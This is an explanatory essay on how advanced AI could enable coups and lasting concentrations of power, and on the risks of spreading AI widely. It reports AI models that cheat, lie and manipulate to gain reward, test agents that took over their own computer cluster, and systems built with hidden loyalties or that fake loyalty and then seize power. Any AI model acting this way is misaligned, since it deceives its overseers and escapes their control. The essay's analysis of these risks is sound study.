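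Open-weight models suit these uses because the best of them are less than a year behind the frontier, and a model that can explain fractions this year will still be able to next year. A ministry can adapt one to a local language and keep using it if relations with the developer's country worsen. The ministry would need hardware, electricity and people who can adapt the model. Korinek and Stiglitz think governments would have to pay for much of this, since private clinics and schools are often too small to do so.

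The World Bank says that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. That is extremely optimistic if it refers to income. A century of growth at 2% a year multiplies income by seven, and achieving that in ten years would require growth of 22% a year. Even matching a century of 1% growth would require more than 10% a year, about as fast as China grew in its best decade. The claim is more believable for particular services, such as basic diagnosis or tutoring, because software can reach a million people long before a country can train enough doctors.

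Many of the places that need help most lack the conditions to benefit from AI. The Bank for International Settlements' *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) finds that gains vary widely among emerging economies and depend heavily on digital infrastructure, skills and institutions. Countries short of doctors often lack reliable electricity too, so middle-income countries may benefit first.

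Better public services would not replace lost export income either, since health care and schooling for a country's own people bring in little foreign currency. A country could improve its clinics and still struggle to pay for imported medicines because its garment factories had closed.

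## How a small group could take over a state

Anyone who seizes a state today needs many people's help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to keep paying salaries and passing on orders, and most other people have to conclude that resistance is pointless. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* that the outcome depends mainly on what officers expect one another to do. Most of them don't want to fight their colleagues, so they try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters try to seize the radio station early because officers who hear that the coup has succeeded will probably go along with it, and the coup will succeed if enough of them do.

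Suppose plotters command two of an army's ten battalions. If the other eight commanders expect each other to stay loyal, they will stay loyal and the coup will fail, but if they expect each other to switch sides, they will switch, even if their opinions of the government are the same in both cases. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

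A plot also has to stay secret until it starts. If each helper has a 1% chance of reporting it, a plot with 10 helpers has about a 90% chance of staying secret. With 100 helpers the chance is 37%, and with 500 it is less than 1%. Real plotters choose their helpers more carefully than this, but they still have to ask people who might say no.

Even a successful ruler still needs other people. Armitage (2026), in *Regime Fragility in the United States*, reports that two-thirds of the dictators in political scientist Milan Svolik's data were removed by their own insiders. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* examines businesses, unions, security forces and faith groups under dictatorships and in weakening democracies since the Cold War. It puts the chance of stopping a democracy's decline at about 7.5% when its defenders rely on courts, legislation and voting alone, and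 at about 53% when there is also broad civil resistance. This may be partly because people protest more readily against a ruler who is already weak. But the difference is large, and much of civil resistance consists of people refusing to do their jobs.

In *These Parchment Barriers*, the first post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, Dean warns that AI may soon let a state do without the cooperation of its soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He speaks only for himself.

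### What AI could replace

Writing in 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI systems much more capable than those of the time. These systems would be better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could also control robots. They calculate that by 2030 one company might run 1 to 10 billion copies, each as efficient as a human brain and working about five times as many hours as a person. That looks far too high next to Restrepo's figure, which equates all the world's computers to at most 100,000 brains. But even 10,000 tireless experts who never leaked the plan would give plotters more help than any coup leader has had.

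Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI staff loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

AI staff could become loyal to one leader without anybody planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis. As formal commander of the armed forces, the head of state asks that the robots follow his orders. The developer trains them to obey both him and the law, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. That question would be hard to settle even with plenty of time, because in a constitutional crisis a court and a president may each claim that the law supports them, and a robot would have to side with one.

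Replacing soldiers with copies of one AI system also removes the safeguard of having many people decide separately whether to obey an illegal order. A few soldiers' refusals may be enough to stop the rest, but copies of the same system will probably all make the same decision. If the developer has trained the system well, the whole force will refuse, which would be better protection than any human army offers, but otherwise the whole force will obey.

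A system with a hidden loyalty would work normally for the institution that bought it but serve somebody else when it mattered. Forethought considers executives of AI companies the most likely beneficiaries, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try to create such a system. In 2025 it thought that secretly building a hidden loyalty into a prominent system would be very difficult, because it takes a lot of technical work and the known examples of deceptive training are easy to discover. The danger would grow as AI systems took over the work of building their successors, since fewer people would be in a position to notice. Detection methods will also improve, but nobody knows whether they will improve faster than methods of hiding loyalties.

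Exclusive access matters because ordinary people, rival politicians and the police could use strong AI to defend themselves if they had it. Staff at AI companies already use models before the public does, and with fewer restrictions. Forethought expects access to narrow further as models become more dangerous, until perhaps only a chief executive or a few officials can use the strongest ones freely. Safety rules could contribute to this. A rule that kept a powerful hacking model away from 5,000 employees, but not from their chief executive, would reduce the risk of a leak but make a coup more likely.

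Each of these can lead to the others. In a Forethought story set in 2030, the head of an American government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, so he has these systems make every later system secretly loyal to him, including the ones that control the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House. The story requires one project to be so far ahead that no outside inspector can check its work. It doesn't require bad intentions, since the man apparently believes he is preventing something worse.

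### A coup with the army's own machines

If an army had already deployed autonomous weapons, plotters could gain control of them in three ways. The weapons could be openly under one person's command, they could be secretly built to obey the plotters, or the plotters could hack them.

Open command needs the least technical skill because the machines would be doing what their designers intended. Present-day military AI systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If armies keep that design but remove the operators, nobody is left to refuse an unlawful order. The alternative is a machine that judges for itself whether an order is lawful, but commanders have good reason to dislike that idea, since a machine that wrongly refused an order in battle could get their soldiers killed.

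Taking over a state by hacking its military would require a large advantage over the defenders. An attacker would have to seize or disable many systems at once, before anyone could respond, and the army would presumably be using AI to look for the same weaknesses. Hackers already get into military networks, but they can't take control of an army that way because the weapons still need people to operate them.

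Plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep the others from intervening. If the plotters had two battalions out of ten, both made up of machines, the commanders of the other eight could no longer hope that those two would back down. They would have to choose between fighting and giving in, and some who would otherwise have stayed loyal might give in. But they might also find it easier to fire on robots than on fellow soldiers, in which case a partly automated coup could be bloodier than an ordinary one without being more likely to succeed.

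### A force built in private

A company or an official might instead build a new military force, which would work even if the army had no autonomous weapons. AI systems would design the weapons and robots would make them, leaving few human workers to alert the authorities. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

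Even with cheap labour, a force large enough to fight an army would need metal, electricity, land and somewhere to test its weapons, and suppliers and neighbours would notice. This route is more plausible if AI can invent a small, decisive weapon that could be made in a few buildings, but no one can say in advance whether such a weapon is possible.

Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* offers the East India Company as a precedent. The company began as a trading business, then acquired its own army, fought wars, collected taxes and governed much of India. This shows that a private company can conquer a country, but the East India Company did so thousands of miles from London and never overpowered its home state. The British government took the company's territories away in 1858.

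The newspaper compares it with SpaceX, whose satellites can keep armies in contact on the battlefield. Such a company can obstruct a government without weapons by withdrawing its service, but that is much less power than being able to give the government orders. The government could also respond by seizing the satellites' control rooms.

### An elected leader who dismantles the checks

Presidents already extend their power without military force or AI. *The Legal Path to Autocracy* (Pousadela, 2026) describes how leaders in several African countries and elsewhere have used constitutional amendments, courts and parliaments to stay in office beyond their original limits.

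AI could give a leader who wanted to take over a state better advice on strategy, more effective propaganda and a list of the weak points in the constitution. It could also make officials easier to replace. Suppose a president tells the tax agency to investigate opposition donors. Today some officials would refuse, resign or talk to the press. If 10,000 of them left, the agency might need years to train their successors, and in the meantime the government would be short of money. If AI systems could do the work, the agency might need only weeks to replace them. A court could still rule that the investigations were illegal, but courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and by then the officials might be AI systems that gave priority to the president's instructions.

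Such a leader also benefits from the uncertainty that makes an ordinary coup difficult. Plotters in a sudden coup have to convince everyone that they are winning, but when a president removes one check at a time, the president's opponents are the ones who have to coordinate. Each step may be legal, or at least arguably so, and there may never be a moment when everyone knows it is time to refuse.

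This route requires less advanced technology than the military ones, since a government can automate its offices before anybody has a good robot soldier. But it is slow and happens in public, so opponents have time to organise. Truthdig gives three recent cases in which a leader or ruling party lost needed support. Brazilian businesses turned against Jair Bolsonaro, parts of the Catholic Church in Poland withdrew their support from the Law and Justice Party, and defectors from Viktor Orbán's own party led the coalition that defeated him in Hungary. AI systems could do a civil servant's work but could not easily replace a bishop or a voter, so the leader would still have to win elections, rig them or stop holding them.

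### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the forum user nonplus (2026), attempts to quantify these routes. Published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, it estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment.

Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. In the two likeliest routes, an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or a democracy's elected leader forms an alliance with a leading AI company. The leaders of AI companies acting without a head of government account for only about 8% of the risk, mainly because a company's own government can see that it is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Companies are involved in more than 8% of the risk, though, because one would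 also be a partner in the alliance with an elected leader.

The 23% is not an estimate of how likely a coup is. It includes cases without one, such as an autocrat who already rules his own country and overtakes the democracies. A coup in a country with no influence over AI would not count, because the coup's leaders would not control humanity's future. Rule by a party committee of 200 people would not count either, although everybody outside the committee might find it just as bad.

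The overall chance also depends on how likely it is that superintelligence arrives and that alignment succeeds. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the risk of a takeover by AI itself would be something like 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Suppose that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and that alignment then has a 50% chance of succeeding. The 23% would apply in 40% of possible futures and add about 9 percentage points to the overall risk. The total would be higher, since a small group might also take control with weaker AI.

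nonplus is open about how rough the figures are. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. A model like this can make guesses consistent with one another, but it can't make them more accurate. Small differences in the inputs can also produce large differences in the result. If a route has five steps and each has a 60% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the route has a chance of 8%. With 50% for each step the result is 3%, and with 70% it is 17%. Few people could say whether the right figure for "the army goes along with it" is 50% or 70%.

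Other people's guesses are very different. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance that the world is heading towards stable autocracy above 50%. Its author uses a simulation and expects to be wrong in specific ways. The guesses differ partly because an autocracy can have far more than 25 people in charge. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to attaching precise-looking numbers to catastrophes at all, and recommends examining the paths to them and the assumptions behind the arithmetic. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, but this criticism doesn't require any.

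The most useful part of nonplus's estimate is therefore its explanation of why one route is likelier than another. Heads of government start with an army, a police force and the legal right to command them, while the head of an AI company has to acquire all of these. This difference makes it easy to believe that heads of government account for the larger share of the total, whether that total is 5% or 40%, and it doesn't depend on the five-step arithmetic.

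### Could a company overpower its own government?

Ajeya Cotra takes the danger from companies more seriously in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She begins by observing that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to spot fraud, and armies may need it to defend themselves against other armies' AI.

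Cotra then supposes that an intelligence explosion begins while one company is a few months ahead. She thinks there is a good chance that this company's systems end up vastly more powerful than anyone else's. No other AI would then be good enough to defend people against them, and she writes that we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude" (Anthropic's AI).

A company this far ahead could sell its AI to the police and the army. If that AI were loyal to the company, the government would in effect be employing foreign agents in every department. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra calls this second possibility plausible, again assuming very fast progress.

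nonplus's low figure for companies relies on a government that can see the danger and has the means to stop it. In Cotra's scenario the government may have neither. It can't see the strongest models if the company uses them only internally, and it can't safely act against the company if its own defences run on that company's AI. The disagreement is therefore about timing. A government that steps in early has all its usual powers, including the power to arrest the chief executive. If it waits until the company is indispensable, it may have to ask the company's permission.

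The two positions can both be right, because Cotra describes what could happen if progress is extremely fast, while the 8% is an average over fast and slow progress. Suppose that extremely fast progress has a 25% chance. If a company would take control 20% of the time in that case and 4% of the time otherwise, the average is 8%. Cotra gives no probability of her own, so we can't tell how far apart the two positions are. Her scenario also requires less, since a company could escape all control by its government without its leaders deciding humanity's future.

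History mostly supports nonplus's view on whether governments would step in. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states have kept their monopoly on force by absorbing each powerful new technology, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers. He thinks the US government has begun to do the same with AI, by limiting access to the strongest models and giving intelligence agencies more control over policy. He describes these moves as scrambles, often half-reversed later, but they at least show that the government has noticed. However, tanks and missiles took years to develop, which gave governments more time than they would have in an intelligence explosion.

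If the government does step in, the danger may only shift from companies to the state. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that a partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then decide in detail whose instructions the strongest models follow, which would bring a president much closer to having his own AI workforce. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as telling CBS that a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company could. He would prefer some form of oversight by several democratic governments. Amodei has an interest in this view, since a government might want to take over his company, but nonplus's estimate suggests that, if anything, he understates the risk from governments.

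### Slow armies

Armies often take more than ten years to introduce a new aircraft, so they may also be slow to replace soldiers with machines. Breakthrough Journal makes this objection more generally, contrasting how technologies spread in the real world with the frictionless world of spreadsheets and science fiction. Forethought answers that competition between armies would speed up adoption, especially if AI researchers were producing better weapons every few months and a war seemed near. It adds that partial automation could be enough for a coup.

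This answer is reasonable over twenty years but weak over two. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, if nothing slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. No army could replace most of its soldiers with machines in that time. If superintelligence did come so soon, a coup with the army's own machines would be less likely than a takeover by a private force or by an elected leader with an automated civil service.

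Adopting autonomous weapons slowly could even make Cotra's scenario worse. An army without them is safe from a coup by its own machines but would be weaker against a company that had built its own. The safest army would probably modernise quickly while preventing any one person from commanding all of its machines, but those two aims tend to conflict in an emergency.

### Rivals and courts

Other powerful people would try to stop a coup, and some of them would have advanced AI too. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that competition between several developers makes a monopoly much less likely, and wants people to use each developer's AI to check the others'. This could work well if the leading developer is only as far ahead as leaders have been in recent years. A general who suspected a hidden loyalty in one company's system could have a competitor's system inspect it. But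 after an intelligence explosion, the competitor's system might not be good enough to find anything.

Competition between companies does much less to stop a head of government from taking over the state. If five companies sell AI to the same ministry and all five systems obey the minister, the number of suppliers makes no difference. Competition protects the public against a president only if at least one company can refuse him and stay in business, which depends on the courts.

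Courts are slow, but they deter illegal acts before they rule on them. An official has a reason to refuse an order that a judge may later call illegal, because he could go to prison for obeying it. An AI system can't be deterred this way and will refuse only if its developers have trained it to. If AI systems replaced officials, a legal threat that once applied to thousands of people would apply mainly to the few who gave the orders and trained the systems.

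Forethought also points out that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against coups, because none of them can be sure of winning and the losers could lose everything. Someone confident of winning would have less reason to agree, so these protections will be easier to introduce before any company or leader is far ahead.

### Whether plotters could trust their AI

A plotter who replaces human helpers with AI has to trust it to carry out the coup and then hand over power, which would be rash on present evidence. Christiano and Wiblin report that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that was running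 the test.

The objection is much weaker if developers solve alignment, as nonplus's estimate assumes. Even if they don't, the problem would not deter an ambitious person who believed the company's assurances. Forethought considers a case in which plotters use an AI system that only pretends to be loyal. Their coup might well succeed for a time, until the system seized power for itself, and their mistake would leave everyone else no better off.

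Even if the AI were perfectly obedient, the plotters would still have to worry about whom it obeyed. A president who allied himself with an AI company would have to trust that its systems would obey him and not the chief executive. He probably couldn't check this himself, and each outside expert he brought in to examine the systems would be one more person who might report the plot. The chief executive would have to trust the president not to arrest him and take over the company once the coup had succeeded.

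## How harmful concentrated control would be, and how long it could last

A small group that took power with obedient AI might treat everyone else cruelly or kindly. Some of the harms people expect from concentrated control depend on how the group treats others, but some would occur even if it were kind.

| Harm | Does it take a cruel ruler? |
|---|---|
| Atrocity | Usually, although a ruler with fanatical beliefs or bad judgement may kill as many people |
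| Poverty | No, indifference is enough |
| Loss of political voice | No, it comes with concentrated control |
| A narrower range of values shaping the future | No, kind rulers have blind spots too |

Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians. 80,000 Hours argues that democracy usually prevents such atrocities because a government needs broad support for its general direction, and that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. The second point applies best to coups, since a chief executive whose company slowly outgrew its government might be no worse than other chief executives, at least at first. But most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who would object if they didn't, and a ruler whose staff, police and army were all machines would not depend on anyone.

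Poverty requires no malice. People could become poor simply because a ruler who no longer needed their work never thought about them.

Even if the ruler treated people well, they would have no say in what happened to them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can stop being kind whenever he likes. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, so most of humanity has no meaningful vote to lose. But these people would lose other influence, such as the ability to strike or to frighten a government with protests.

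The narrowing of values is the least obvious harm. If a council of well-meaning Romans had fixed the law forever, slavery would still be legal. 80,000 Hours argues that when many people share power, some of them will think hard about what is right, and their disagreements will make others think too. A thoughtful ruler might reflect more than the average voter, but would draw on a much smaller range of experience than a large group would. 80,000 Hours considers this reasoning brittle, and gives a fair bit of weight to the simpler intuition that a handful of people shouldn't decide everyone's future. The harm from a ruler's blind spots also depends on how long they last, since later generations can correct a mistake only if they have the power to.

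### Why past dictatorships softened or fell

In an extract published on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Communist rule there ended in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

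Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. He also thinks comparison with other countries weakened these regimes, because Soviet party members could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises how he thinks these weaknesses could disappear. A single totalitarian government might rule the world, or every government might become totalitarian, leaving no better alternative for comparison. Technology might also improve surveillance, allow rulers to engineer their subjects' behaviour, or let leaders live much longer.

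In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) consider these and other reasons why states have been unstable. AI would most directly reduce the threat of rebellion, because a ruler with machine workers and soldiers would have little to fear from strikes or revolts. Replacing insiders with AI would also remove the people who most often overthrow dictators.

Ageing currently does little to limit how long dictators rule, because coups, wars and elections usually remove them first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. If AI prevented coups, wars and elections, the ruler's death would become a much bigger obstacle to lasting rule.

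Foreign enemies are harder for a regime to deal with. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. A single world power would have no such rivals, but no totalitarian state has come close to that position. As 80,000 Hours points out, to secure lasting control a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. A coup in one country, even a powerful one, would achieve only part of this.

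### Surveillance and persuasion

Watching a whole population currently takes many people. If one officer can follow the calls and messages of 50 people, a country of 50 million needs a million officers, and any of them might warn a friend. If AI could do the same work for $20 a person each year, it would cost $1 billion a year, and there would be no officers to give warnings.

The AI would still make mistakes. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of about 50 million are plotting against the government, and the system detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The government would then have a list of 4,500 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. Human detectives could not investigate so many suspects, but AI might be able to, and a cruel ruler might not bother to separate the innocent from the guilty.

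A dominant regime might not need to watch everything. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could survive by preventing others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space. People could then criticize the government freely, because their criticism would have no effect.

A ruler could also try to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Oxford University or AISI, tested how good AI is at this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The second experiment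 repeated the test after the human debaters had received coaching.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

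The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

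The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A state has no reason to limit its own systems in this way.

Shifting someone's opinion of a policy by about 13 points, measured right after a chat, is a much smaller change than making that person loyal to a dictator. People who feared the government might avoid its chatbot, or learn to give the answers the government wanted. 80,000 Hours also concedes that people may already be quite good at resisting manipulation.

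But a ruler could use AI to repeat the conversation far more often than any human campaign could. Holding one 14-minute conversation with each of 50 million people would take about 5,800 canvassers working full-time for a year. Holding one with each person every day would take more than two million. In a democracy, opponents can use AI to argue back, which may partly cancel out the effects, but under concentrated control only one side would have the best systems. That side might not even need a campaign, since it could slightly bias the AI advice people already rely on without their noticing.

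### Rule after the ruler's death

Lock-in would require a regime to outlast its founders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make this possible by carrying out a dead ruler's wishes. The ruler could spend years explaining his views to an AI system, which could then answer new questions on his behalf. A text like the Bible can't be used this way, because nobody can ask its writers about a dilemma that modern technology has created.

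Computers can store such a system almost perfectly. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage, and the computer uses the version most copies share, three copies reduce the chance of an error to about 1 in 3,400. Five copies reduce it to about 1 in 100,000. These figures hold only if each copy is damaged independently. The regime would therefore keep copies in many places, so that no single earthquake or fire could destroy them all.

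It is less certain that the AI would keep the same goals. An AI that keeps learning may gradually come to value different things, as people do. To prevent this, the regime could keep an unchanged copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know about each new problem, and let it decide. The regime could also have many copies vote, which would cancel out random changes but not changes that most of the copies shared. At the extreme, it could stop all new philosophy and technology so that the AI never faced a question its founder hadn't answered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of no convincing argument that complete stability is impossible, but they can't rule out every source of change.

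They conclude that a regime which already dominated the world could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. Their argument also assumes that developers have solved alignment. If alignment remains unsolved, they expect permanent rule by misaligned AI to be a more likely alternative to such a regime than human politics as usual.

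A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. At 0.1%, it has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk below one in a million, which no human institution has ever come near. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that a regime wouldn't need so low a risk at the start. It could first make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries. That is plausible if stability gets easier with practice, but a regime that made one serious mistake early on would never reach the later stages.

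Even some people who take lock-in seriously think the case for it is incomplete. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists it among the weakest parts of the blog's argument about this century's importance, and calls the blog's main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* begins with a request for any plausible way such a state could last more than a hundred generations. One reply suggests that the state might use genetic engineering to make people more docile.

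The regime wouldn't have to last millions of years to do most of the harm. For someone who is forty when it begins, fifty years would probably be the rest of their life. Whether it lasts for millions of years matters mainly to people who give great weight to future generations.

### Could a powerful ruler be good for most people?

The more the economy produced, the smaller the share its owner would have to give up to support everyone else. Suppose one person in the ten-person economy owns machines that do all the work. Giving each of the other nine their old income of 6.2 would take about 19% of an output of 300, but less than 2% of an output of 3,000. 80,000 Hours accepts that most people could end up materially better off than the richest people today if those in power allowed it.

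Nothing would oblige the owner to keep paying, but at 2% there would be little temptation to stop. The larger problem is that a little ill will would also be enough to end the payments. If each of ten successive rulers has a 95% chance of being generous, the chance that all ten are generous is only 60%. Great wealth is therefore a good reason not to fear immediate poverty, but a weaker reason not to fear it over several generations.

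A ruler whom nobody could overthrow might still repress people, despite having less reason to. Autocrats censor newspapers and torture dissidents partly because they fear losing power, but Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) gives strong evidence against relying on a secure ruler to be less repressive. Governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China killed more than 100 million civilians during the twentieth century, and only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to stay in power. Its main purpose was to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers.

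AI might make terror unnecessary for some of those goals. If machines do the farming, a ruler who wants a bigger harvest doesn't need to terrorise farmers. But a ruler who wants everyone to hold the right beliefs has as much reason for terror as before, and no longer has to worry that it will provoke a revolt. The years before the ruler became secure could also be extremely violent.

The people who gained power might mean well. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone might take control reluctantly to stop others from building unsafe AI. It doesn't find this very convincing, because good intentions might not last once other people's interests became inconvenient and ignoring them had no consequences.

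A better reply than trusting the ruler's character is that if AI can carry out a dead ruler's wishes, it can also hold a living ruler to a promise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that AI systems with fixed goals could make commitments enforceable, and that the methods that could preserve a tyranny could also preserve democratic voting or basic rights. A well-meaning ruler could order the systems to guarantee everyone an income and a vote, and to refuse any later order to take them away. But a ruler who did this would give up much of the control that made the promise necessary. The ruler would also have to act while still willing, and other people would need a way to check that the systems really would refuse.

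### What experts expect by 2030

After reading the book in which his chapter appeared, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that of all the threats it covered, including his own subject, only nuclear war gave him pause. He still thought small risks deserved study. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death for seven billion people is worth $70 billion.

More recent opinion among AI specialists is gloomier. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated how much harm each would do by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Each expert rated only risks in their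 own field, so about 80 rated power centralisation.

The experts gave power centralisation a mean severity rating of 3.47, just behind three risks tied for first at 3.49. They put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18%, or 11% if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. When they could choose their top three concerns from the whole list, 23.5% included power centralisation, behind only weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

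The 18% covers several kinds of catastrophic harm, not only dictatorship. More than a million deaths, "authoritarian lock-in", or a financial loss of more than $100 billion would each count as catastrophic. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would be enough, even in a world that was otherwise flourishing. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad.

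The category is also very broad. Its full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and it covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to greater inequality. In their explanations, one expert cited the ten companies that make up 38% of the S&P 500, and another described large AI companies driving start-ups out of business. Neither example involves anyone taking over a state, so the 18% can't be used to check nonplus's estimate of 23%, which is about fewer than 25 people controlling humanity's future.

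The figure may also overestimate what it does measure. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than skilled forecasters do. The 95% confidence interval, from 12% to 25%, doesn't account for either problem.

The experts expected pragmatic measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 for dangerous AI capabilities. One of them called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. But the survey didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have had different policies in mind.

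## Why spreading AI widely could also end badly

Giving everyone equally strong AI might prevent rule by a few, but most people could still lose, even if every system obeyed its user perfectly. A single malicious person might use one to kill large numbers of people. People might also lose their influence without anyone intending harm, because every firm, government and publisher gained a little by relying on AI instead of people.

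### A few destroyers among millions

Leo Szilard worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Fortunately, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have such weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough to build one. Any inventive science student could have destroyed a city, and Bostrom expects people would have fled cities and given up glass and electricity.

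Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. The world is semi-anarchic because states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also differ so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

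The danger depends on how many people have the means. If *N* people could each cause a disaster, and each does so in a given year with probability *p*, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The table sets *p* at one in a million.

| People able to cause a disaster | Share of attempts that defences stop | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
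| 1,000,000 | None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 100 | None | 0.01% | 0.5% |

If the number of people able to cause a disaster with AI rises from a hundred to a million, a disaster goes from unlikely to probable. A defence that stops 99% of attempts removes most of the danger in any given year, but still leaves a large chance of disaster within a lifetime.

Nobody has measured *p*. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is both willing to commit mass destruction and impossible to deter, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. But he gives no count, and not everyone who is willing would act in a given year. If only one in 100 million acted each year, a million capable people would produce the 1% in the second row without any defences. The rate is unlikely to be zero, since the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get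 nuclear and biological weapons. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but Bostrom expects one attack to inspire others.

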